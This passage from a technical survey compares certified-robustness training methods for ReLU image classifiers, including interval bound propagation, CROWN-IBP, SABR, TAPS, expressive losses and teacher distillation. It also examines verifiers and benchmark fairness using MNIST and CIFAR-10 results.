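IBP is weakest at the start of training, when its bounds are so wide that the loss gives little information about the network and training may diverge. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with CROWN-IBP, which uses a better bound early on and is named after CROWN, a form of linear relaxation. Like Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN puts a sloping line above each unstable ReLU, but it chooses the line below according to the neuron's range. If the range extends further above zero than below it, the lower line has slope 1. Otherwise it is flat.

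Full CROWN is slow because it runs a separate backward calculation for every neuron. CROWN-IBP gets the ranges of the hidden neurons from intervals and runs the backward calculation only for the roughly ten final margins. The loss uses a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP margin and the plain interval margin. Both are valid lower bounds, so their average is too. All the weight is on the tighter CROWN-IBP bound at first and shifts to the interval bound as the radius grows, so the last part of training is pure IBP.

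This raised certified accuracy to 92.98% on MNIST at 0.3 and to 33.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result is one point above the published IBP figure, but the fairer comparison is with the best plain IBP run in the same study, which reached 29.19%, almost four points lower. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept the full weight on the tighter bound throughout training and reached 53.97%, level with Wong and colleagues.

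### Initialisation, normalisation and dead neurons

CROWN-IBP took 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found two reasons why IBP needed such long schedules.

One problem was the starting weights. A layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Standard initialisation schemes are designed to keep the network's ordinary signals stable, and they don't control interval width. With the common Xavier scheme the factor is √n/4, which is over 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

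The other cause was dead neurons. A neuron that is always off outputs exactly zero, an interval of no width, so the easiest way for training to tighten the bounds is to switch neurons off. In one of Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, about 91% of the neurons were off whatever the perturbation, and only 7% were always on. Batch normalisation, which rescales and recentres each layer's values, helps because it shifts the intervals back towards zero. Earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or none. Shi and colleagues put it after every layer, and the share of dead neurons fell to 76%. They also added two penalties during the ramp, one on intervals that widen from layer to layer and one on an imbalance between neurons that are on and off. Both penalties fade to zero by the time the radius reaches its target.

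| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Passes through CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 91.95% | 32.04% | 3,200 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 92.98% | 33.06% | 3,200 |
| IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes (2021) | 93.10% | 34.97% | 160 |

The saving in computation is the most solid of these gains. Training took 2.6 hours on one graphics card, against about 58 card-hours for the fastest earlier version of CROWN-IBP. The accuracy gains are smaller than they look, because the 34.97% is the best of five runs, whose mean was 34.42%, and the last step on MNIST amounts to twelve test images.

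In an ablation on CIFAR-10, plain IBP without batch normalisation averaged 30.57% on the short schedule. Adding batch normalisation after every layer raised this to 32.99%, and the new initialisation and penalties added another 1.4 points. Batch normalisation, an ordinary architectural component, was therefore enough for plain IBP to match CROWN-IBP in a twentieth of the passes. The tighter bound had probably helped partly by compensating for a badly set-up network.

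### The paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues tested the pattern systematically. They trained the same networks with five relaxations, certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, and scored each relaxation's tightness based on how much it could certify on an undefended MNIST network. The table gives their results for convolutional networks. "Smooth in weights" means the bound is a simple function of the weights, without the high-degree terms described below.

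| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Smooth in weights | MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
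| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

On MNIST the order is almost exactly reversed. The loosest bound trained the best network, and the two tightest bounds trained the worst.

The hybrid zonotope is strictly tighter than intervals, so on any fixed network it certifies every image that intervals certify. The best possible weights for the zonotope must therefore do at least as well as the best possible weights for intervals. Since the network trained with the zonotope did worse, gradient descent must have failed to find good weights; the bounds are not defective as proofs. The remaining question is why the tighter losses are harder to minimise.

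Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise. They tracked the size of the weights in one layer of a small MNIST network as the radius rose to 0.3. Under the method of Wong and colleagues, the weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly from a radius of about 0.2, where the verified error began to climb. Under CROWN-IBP, they kept growing. This evidence comes from one small network, and the shrinking weights might just as easily be a symptom of failed training as its cause.

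### Cliffs and ripples in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss besides tightness. One is continuity. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + w), where x runs from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable bias close to zero, has a true minimum of 0. When w is zero or negative, CROWN puts a flat line under the ReLU and gets this minimum exactly. As soon as w is positive, the range reaches further above zero than below it, CROWN switches to the line of slope 1, and the bound drops to w − 1, or nearly −1. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. In a large network, the same kind of jump occurs wherever a neuron's range is balanced around zero. The hybrid zonotope also has jumps, at the points where a neuron stops being unstable. Intervals and Wong and Kolter's bound have no jumps.

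The other property is sensitivity, the complexity of the bound as a function of the weights. Wong and Kolter multiply each unstable neuron by u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers. The bound is therefore a ratio of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. By Jovanović and colleagues' formula, the degree can reach 60,000 for three linear layers of 100 neurons each. Such a function can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck. By contrast, the interval bound is piecewise linear if only the first layer's weights move along a line.

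The table fits this account, since intervals are the only relaxation with both properties in their favour. But it compares only five relaxations, and intervals differ from the other four in more than these two ways. An experiment that altered only intervals gives stronger evidence. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which makes the bound looser but keeps it continuous. In other versions, the widening never exceeded that amount but jumped as the bounds moved, making the bound strictly tighter but discontinuous. At one setting on MNIST, the continuous version reached 80.0%, while a tighter version with few jumps reached 81.8%. The version with the most frequent jumps averaged only 57.0%, and its results varied widely between runs. Discontinuity alone can therefore severely harm training, but the benefit of a tighter bound outweighs the harm from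 a modest amount of it.

Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations in several ways, but none of the modified versions beat plain intervals. Each change was meant to repair one bad property and usually made another worse. Keeping the lower line in CROWN at slope 1 removes the switch described above but creates a new jump where neurons turn off. A fully continuous variant was much looser than CROWN and trained worse.

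Lee and colleagues (2021) blamed a related property, the loss's lack of smoothness, and optimised the relaxation to obtain tighter bounds and a smoother loss. Shi and colleagues report that this method certified 30.30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, less than CROWN-IBP had already achieved. Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee's theory assumes a continuous loss, which is false for three of the five relaxations in the table. The theory may still apply to Wong and Kolter's bound, which is continuous but trains poorly.

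### Networks that fit their own bounds

Tight bounds train badly because their losses are rough. Intervals, though usually loose, can still certify images because looseness depends on the network as well as the method, and IBP training changes the network until its intervals are nearly exact. For the MNIST network at radius 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of the test images and the complete verifier certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The gap was much wider at 2/255, where IBP has no advantage: intervals certified 44.12% and the complete verifier 50.02%.

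In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out when interval bounds are exact. They began with networks of two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, and no ReLUs. The true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|ε, while layer-by-layer intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε. The only difference is that the interval calculation takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices instead of after. If an input reaches an output along one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1, the paths cancel in the true radius but add 2ε to the interval radius. The intervals are exact only if all paths between each input and each output have the same sign.

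That condition is very restrictive. With d inputs and d outputs, the combined weight matrix has d² signs, of which in general only 2d − 1 can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. A network that meets the condition has much less freedom to fit the data, which would explain why IBP networks are less accurate on clean images. The IBP network that set the 8/255 record classified 49.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network of the time reached 87.30%.

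Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so a ratio of 1 means the interval is exact. In a newly initialised linear network, this ratio falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, which agrees with the very wide ranges that Wong and Kolter saw. In experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training raised the ratio almost to 1, while training methods without intervals barely changed it. Adding width improved certified accuracy, but adding depth did not.

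Zhang and colleagues had already seen one consequence of this adaptation when they certified IBP-trained networks by other methods. On MNIST at 0.3, intervals certified 89.32% of the images, CROWN 34.74%, and the bound of Wong and colleagues 2.23%, so the supposedly tighter relaxations were far looser on these networks. The neuron ReLU(x + w) shows how this can happen. Just above w = 0, its lower bound is nearly −1 under CROWN and 0 under intervals. The usual ranking of relaxations is only an observation about ordinary networks, except for pairs such as the hybrid zonotope and intervals.

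Mao and colleagues found, however, that methods which propagate boxes smaller than the full perturbation ball train better networks than IBP does, even though they raise the ratio less and so leave the intervals less exact. Much of the regularisation in plain IBP therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

### Attempts to train with tight bounds

The most developed early attempt to make tight bounds trainable was COLT, by Balunović and Vechev (2020). It trains the network one layer at a time. Once the early layers are fixed, a convex relaxation encloses all their possible outputs, and an attack searches this enclosure for points on which to train the remaining layers. This avoids running gradient descent through a tight bound on the whole network. Shi and colleagues list COLT's result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 51.7% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP did better on both, with 54.5%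 and 30.5%, when Zhang and colleagues kept half the weight on the clean loss.

Balauca and colleagues later proposed Gaussian loss smoothing, which keeps the tight bound but trains on the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. Averaging makes abrupt drops in the loss gradual. For the neuron ReLU(x + w), the smoothed bound begins to fall before w reaches zero, so the gradient shows that a drop is ahead. However, the average has to be estimated from samples, and each sample requires computing the bound again, which already takes a lot of computation.

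Tight bounds kept an advantage in one standard setting, CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Shi and colleagues' improved IBP certified 52.85% of the images there, while a version of CROWN-IBP that kept its linear bound to the end of training certified 56.39%. This is probably because a small perturbation leaves fewer neurons unstable, so the relaxation has fewer discontinuities and training with intervals gains less from reshaping the network. By 2023, according to Mao and colleagues, all the leading certified training methods combined interval bounds with adversarial attacks.

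## What did combining attacks with bounds add?

Training on interval bounds makes a network easy to certify but greatly reduces its clean accuracy. Training on attacks reduces accuracy less, but verifiers can hardly certify the resulting network. The methods that have led among ReLU networks since 2022 combine the two. Their training loss is unsound, meaning it can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees nothing. A bad training loss can leave few images certifiable, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole perturbation ball.

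### Why intervals over the whole ball cost accuracy

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, separate the interval loss into two parts. For each rival class, the interval calculation gives a range for the rival's lead over the correct class. The worst case is the centre of this range plus its half-width. Lowering the centre makes the network more accurate, and shrinking the half-width makes it easier to certify. These aims generally conflict, and if the half-width is very large, training reduces it by giving up accuracy. Much of that half-width comes from looseness in the bound rather than real vulnerability, so the network loses more accuracy than robustness requires, which the literature calls over-regularisation.

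Müller and colleagues measured that the half-width grew by a factor of between 10 and 100 in most linear and convolutional layers. ReLUs shrink the intervals again, but they shrink wide ones by a smaller proportion. If a neuron's input interval is centred on −1 and has a half-width of 0.5, the neuron is always off and its output interval has no width. With a half-width of 1.5, the input runs from −2.5 to 0.5, so the output runs from 0 to 0.5 and has a half-width of 0.25. Doubling the input's half-width to 3 makes the output run from 0 to 2, which quadruples its half-width to 1.

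Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever the box centres tend to be negative, as they do in trained networks. Shrinking the input box should therefore reduce the looseness at the output more than proportionally.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), runs intervals over only a small part of the ball. For each training image it does the following:

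1. A PGD attack looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss.
2. The program sets the radius of a small box to λε, where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. It centres the box on the attack point, or as near to it as it can without any of the box leaving the ball.
4. It carries the small box through the network with ordinary interval arithmetic and trains on the resulting loss.

For a single pixel with value 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the box has a radius of 0.02. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.6, the box is centred at 0.58 and covers 0.56 to 0.60. Setting λ to 1 gives IBP, and the method approaches adversarial training as λ shrinks to 0. One CIFAR-10 experiment with this method at 2/255 used λ = 0.05, so the box extended only a tenth of a grey level in each direction.

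Two measurements from CIFAR-10 at 2/255 support the explanation. The first is how closely the direction in which each loss pushes the weights matches the direction that would most improve clean accuracy, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. IBP scored 0.56 and SABR 0.81. The second is the share of ReLUs that were active on unperturbed images. It was 26.2% for IBP and 35.9% for SABR, which is close to the 36.5% for adversarial training.

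At 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, up from 66.84% and 52.85% for the 2021 version of IBP. Earlier methods had already made most of the ten-point gain in certified accuracy. COLT, the layer-by-layer method from 2020, certified 60.5%, and IBP-R, a 2022 method that adds a penalty on unstable neurons to adversarial training, certified 61.97%. SABR's main advance was to do well at both radii. At 8/255 it certified 35.13%, while COLT and IBP-R certified only 27.5% and 27.87%, far behind IBP.

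### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

SABR shrinks the input box and uses intervals in every layer. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which keeps the full input box but uses intervals only in the first part of the network. These intervals form a box containing all the hidden values an attacker could cause, and many that no attacker could. A PGD attack then searches this box for the values that most increase the loss after the remaining layers. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

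COLT works in a similar way but has to freeze the early layers, because no gradient passes from the attack back to the box. Moving an edge of the box moves an attack point that lies on it, but a small movement has no effect on a point in the interior, so the early layers would learn nothing from that point. Mao and colleagues connected the attack to the box by letting the edge's influence fade gradually, from full strength at the edge to none at the middle of the box. This invented gradient lets the whole network train together, and it worked better than the exact gradient.

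TAPS also runs a separate attack for each rival class and combines the worst results. With a single attack per image and only one ReLU layer in the attacked part, training on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 collapsed to 31.47% clean accuracy. TAPS is slow because the later layers need a full attack for every class.

TAPS estimates the worst-case loss much more precisely than SABR, but this brought almost no improvement in certified accuracy. On a small MNIST network, SABR's average estimation error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS certified only 61.56% of test images, less than SABR. STAPS, which starts TAPS from SABR's small box, certified 62.98%, fourteen images more than SABR.

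### A weighted average does as well

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that precision was the wrong target. In their view a good loss needs a dial, α, that moves it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1, increasing all the way. They call such a loss expressive. SABR has this property, with λ as the dial, but so does something much simpler. Their MTL-IBP (the letters stand for multi-task learning) minimises

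(1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (IBP loss).

CC-IBP (CC stands for convex combination) averages one step earlier, mixing the margin at the attack point with the interval lower bound on the margin in the same proportions, then computing the loss from the mixture.

The same α has different effects in CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. Suppose there are two classes, the margin at the attack point is 2, the interval bound on it is −10, and α is 0.01. The cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.13 for the attack and 10.00 for the interval bound. MTL-IBP mixes these losses to get 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 10.00, or about 0.23. CC-IBP mixes the margins first, which gives 1.88, and its loss is 0.14. The gradient with respect to the interval bound is between seven and eight times as large in MTL-IBP here, because CC-IBP's gradient shrinks as the mixed margin grows. That fits the settings that work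 in practice. At 2/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP.

CC-IBP certified 63.78% at 2/255 and 35.27% at 8/255, slightly more than SABR or STAPS at both radii, without TAPS's added complexity. De Palma and colleagues also varied α systematically in CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, and found that the setting with the best estimate of the worst-case loss did not necessarily give the best results, which helps to explain TAPS's results. Training has to produce a network that is accurate and that a particular verifier can verify, and a close estimate of the worst-case loss does not guarantee either.

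### Why these networks need branch and bound

The choice of verifier matters more when training gives less weight to intervals. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and certified each with intervals, with a linear relaxation called DeepPoly, and with the complete verifier MN-BaB. At λ = 1 the three verifiers gave similar results. As λ fell, the accuracy certified by intervals dropped quickly, even though training used intervals. The accuracy certified by MN-BaB rose at first and fell only when λ became very small. DeepPoly's certified accuracy fell more slowly than that of intervals, but it never rose as the networks became more accurate. The rise in certified accuracy since 2021 therefore came from training and verification together, since better verifiers added little for the old networks but the new ones certify poorly without them.

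Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, and a weight controls how strongly the TAPS loss influences training. They tested this on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Training | Seconds per image to verify | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 2.3 | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| TAPS weight 5 | 6.9 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| TAPS weight 15 | 42.8 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% |
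| TAPS weight 20 | 73.7 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| TAPS loss only | 817.1 | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% |

The last three rows cover only as many test images as the verifier could process in two days, about 200 in the last row. Without the IBP loss, the network resisted attacks about as well as the others, but the verifier could prove it robust on fewer than one image in five.

The difficulty comes from unstable neurons. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, interval bounds left 1.18% of ReLUs unstable after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. More unstable neurons can mean more cases for branch and bound to check. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore treats the choice of which neuron to split as the key to scaling, while *Neural Network Verification using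 Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers also tighten their bounds after each split to limit the number of cases.

### What α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB contribute

The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each case quickly. It uses the same kind of backward linear bound as CROWN, but with two sets of adjustable numbers: the α values (unrelated to the α in the training losses), which are the slopes of the lower lines, and the β values, which enforce the splits.

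The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) with a between −2 and 2, shows why the verifier needs to enforce the splits. When the first neuron is on, a is at least 0 and the linear bound is y ≥ a/2. Minimising a/2 over the original range gives −1, which is useless. In this example, the verifier could shorten the range to 0 to 2. In an image network, however, whether a hidden neuron is on can depend on thousands of pixels together, so the inputs that satisfy the condition no longer form a simple box. The verifier instead subtracts βa from the bound, with β at least 0. The bound remains valid because a is never negative in this case, so the subtraction can only lower it. With β = 1/2, the terms cancel and the bound is 0 over the whole original range, which is the exact minimum for this case.

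Any permitted α and β give a valid bound, so the program can adjust them by gradient ascent to improve the bound and stop at any time. The computation also suits graphics cards, which can process many cases at once.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, which uses the same kind of backward pass but aims to need fewer splits. A relaxation that treats each ReLU on its own has limited precision, however well the program chooses the slopes. In the small network, ReLU(a) can never be smaller than ReLU(a − 1), so y can never be negative. A single constraint linking the two outputs proves this exact bound with no splits, whereas separate lines for each neuron cannot prove a bound above −0.5. MN-BaB computes constraints on groups of neurons and adds them to the bound with further multipliers. It also uses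 the multipliers to decide which neuron to split, taking into account how long each possible split would take to process. Ferrari and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 28% on networks that were hard for earlier verifiers.

In practice the slowest step comes last. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* first discards images that the network misclassifies or that AutoAttack can break. It then tries to certify the rest with interval bounds, CROWN, CROWN with tuned slopes, and branch and bound, in that order, moving on only when a method fails. Branch and bound runs for at most 400 seconds, and each image gets at most 1,000 seconds in total. Certifying the test set took about three days for the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, ten times as long as training the network. At 8/255 it took about ten hours.

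### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same CNN7 architecture as the student, the network being trained. The student learns to imitate the teacher while interval bounds keep the student certifiable. The teacher is accurate and hard to attack, but verifiers can certify it on almost no images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a complete verifier certified the 2/255 teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and the 8/255 teacher on none.

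That paper's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the network's last layer. It adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that penalises the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features. The student's features vary across the ball, so CC-Dist uses a mixture of their values at the attack point and their interval bounds, with the same α as in CC-IBP.

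Unusually for this field, the paper reports averages over six training runs. At 2/255, adding the teacher to CC-IBP raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, and in both cases the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.89% to 35.05%, well within the variation between runs. The teacher has to be robust, because with one trained only on clean images, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 62.52%, lower than with no teacher.

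AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches class probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is MTL-IBP with the correct label replaced by the teacher's opinion in the attack term. The replacement gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20%, the student's best margin between them is ln 4, or about 1.4. With an ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never stops pushing for a larger one. The paper suggests that the finite target makes the loss smoother, which is plausible, but its experiments do not isolate this effect.

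AD-CERT certified 98.53% on MNIST at 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3, and 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. The paper also reran CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 with the same teacher, training code and verifier:

| Radius | Method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
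| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |

AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points at 2/255, but this comes from a rerun of CC-Dist in which both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's own paper reports 64.60% certified accuracy at this radius, 4.8 points more than the rerun. Against that figure, AD-CERT's lead is half a point, and its clean accuracy is more than two points lower. In the rerun, CC-Dist was still harder to attack than AD-CERT, so it lost certified accuracy because its robustness was harder to prove, and provability depends heavily on tuning. The AD-CERT paper names the teacher as the main remaining difference from CC-Dist's original set-up, but at 8/255 changing the teacher moved CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only about one point.

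The two papers also don't settle whether matching the teacher's probabilities works better than matching its features. The CC-Dist paper tried matching outputs and got worse results than with features, with 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255. But that version compared the teacher with a mixture of attack and interval margins, and it also kept the ordinary label. AD-CERT uses the teacher only at the attack point and leaves the interval term unchanged. Keeping the teacher out of the interval term may matter more than which layer the student imitates.

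The evidence for AD-CERT is stronger at 8/255, where it averaged 35.78% over three runs, against 34.68% for CC-Dist and 35.05% for MTL-IBP in the same code. The benefit here does not depend entirely on the teacher's robustness, since a teacher trained on clean images gave 35.37% and CC-IBP without a teacher gave 34.80%, though these two figures come from single runs.

Training for provable robustness still lowers accuracy, most clearly when AD-CERT's student is compared with its own teacher. On MNIST, the student lost 0.22 points of clean accuracy at 0.1 and 0.58 at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from the teacher's 88.67% to the student's 79.21% at 2/255, and from 73.55% to 53.69% at 8/255. Attacked accuracy fell less, by about four and five points respectively.

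### Progress at 2/255, near standstill at 8/255

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The CC-IBP row comes from the comparison in the CC-Dist paper, which does not cover MNIST. The MTL-IBP row is from a later rerun in *CTBENCH* (2024), a shared library for certified training, as quoted in the AD-CERT paper. The other rows are the results originally published for each method.

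| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021) | 98.84 / 97.95 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| SABR (2022) | 99.23 / 98.22 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| TAPS (2023) | 99.19 / 98.39 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 49.76 / 35.10 |
| STAPS (2023) | 99.15 / 98.37 | 98.53 / 93.51 | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 |
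| CC-IBP (2023) | – | – | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP (2024 rerun) | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose by more than twelve points between 2021 and 2026. Ten of those points came by 2022, and retuning IBP alone achieves part of the gain. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.87 points, or 87 test images. Clean accuracy at 8/255 rose by almost five points, so the newer networks are better classifiers with about the same guarantee.

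The tuned settings suggest why. CC-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT all give the interval bounds a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's box, as tuned in the CC-Dist paper, covers 1% of the radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. These methods therefore stay much closer to plain IBP at the larger radius. TAPS shows a similar pattern. At 2/255, the accuracy that MN-BaB could certify kept rising as the attack covered more layers, up to a large share of the network. At 8/255, no setting did better than using the attack for a single ReLU layer.

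A stronger verifier would not help much at 8/255. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy at that radius, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. At 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points. Any large gain at 8/255 has to come from a more robust network, and even the attack-trained teacher has only 41.99% accuracy under attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. SortNet, a network built from a different kind of neuron, had already certified 40.39% in 2022, so the dataset is not what limits ReLU networks to about 36%.

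## How much of the reported progress survives a fair comparison?

Between 2021 and 2026, the published certified accuracy of networks trained with interval bounds on CIFAR-10 rose by about twelve points at 2/255 and by less than one at 8/255. The papers reporting these gains used different verifiers, time limits and training code, and put unequal effort into tuning. Two studies have retrained the main methods under common conditions, which shows how much of each rise is due to the methods themselves.

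### Why published figures are hard to compare

The verifier can matter more than the training method. Müller and colleagues certified SABR with the complete verifier MN-BaB but took the figures for rival methods from earlier papers, and the 52.85% they quote for IBP at 2/255 came from an incomplete verifier. The researchers behind *CTBENCH* trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of six methods at 2/255 and certified it in three ways:

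| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Ranking the six methods with interval bounds gives exactly the reverse of the order MN-BaB gives. The choice of complete verifier, however, hardly matters. MN-BaB and OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues used, gave different results for only 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

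Researchers quote published figures for rival methods because rerunning those methods takes so much computation, but the networks behind the figures may differ from their own. De Palma and colleagues compared their 2/255 results with IBP and SABR networks twice as wide as theirs. The extra width favoured the older methods, with the wide IBP network certifying 56.18%. Other practices favour newer methods. According to *CTBENCH*, published figures are typically the best of three training runs, and researchers tune rival methods less carefully than their own.

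*CTBENCH* also reports two faults in how published code computed batch-normalisation statistics, the mean and spread of each layer's values over a batch of images. Some programs split large batches into pieces to save memory and normalised each piece by its own, noisier statistics. Programs also tended to use the current batch's statistics for clean images but a running average over past batches for attacked ones. The clean loss and the robust loss then belonged to two slightly different networks, so training could not properly combine them. *CTBENCH* computes the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout.

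Even with identical code and verifiers, comparing methods by a single pair of clean and certified accuracies can be misleading. Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report results for only one value of it. Two equally good methods will therefore have different results if one is tuned for clean accuracy and the other for certified accuracy.

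### Retuning every method in the same code

*CTBENCH* trains all six methods on CNN7 with the same random seed and certifies them with MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. It reports that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so it chooses each method's settings by grid search, including the strength of a penalty on large weights. For IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45% without the penalty, 55.99% at its best strength and 54.11% at five times that strength.

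The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, *CTBENCH* | 8/255, published | 8/255, *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
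| TAPS | 75.09 / 61.56 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 51.49 / 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 |

At 2/255, IBP gains 3.14 points. About half of this comes from the better verifier, since interval bounds alone certify 54.22% of images on the retuned network. SABR's lead over IBP shrinks from 10 points to 7.6 but remains large.

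At 8/255, every method except CROWN-IBP certifies between 35.11% and 35.41%, a difference of 30 test images. The networks also succeed and fail on largely the same images. All six certified 2,268 of the test images, and another 5,206 were not certified by any of them. If their failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 18 and 766.

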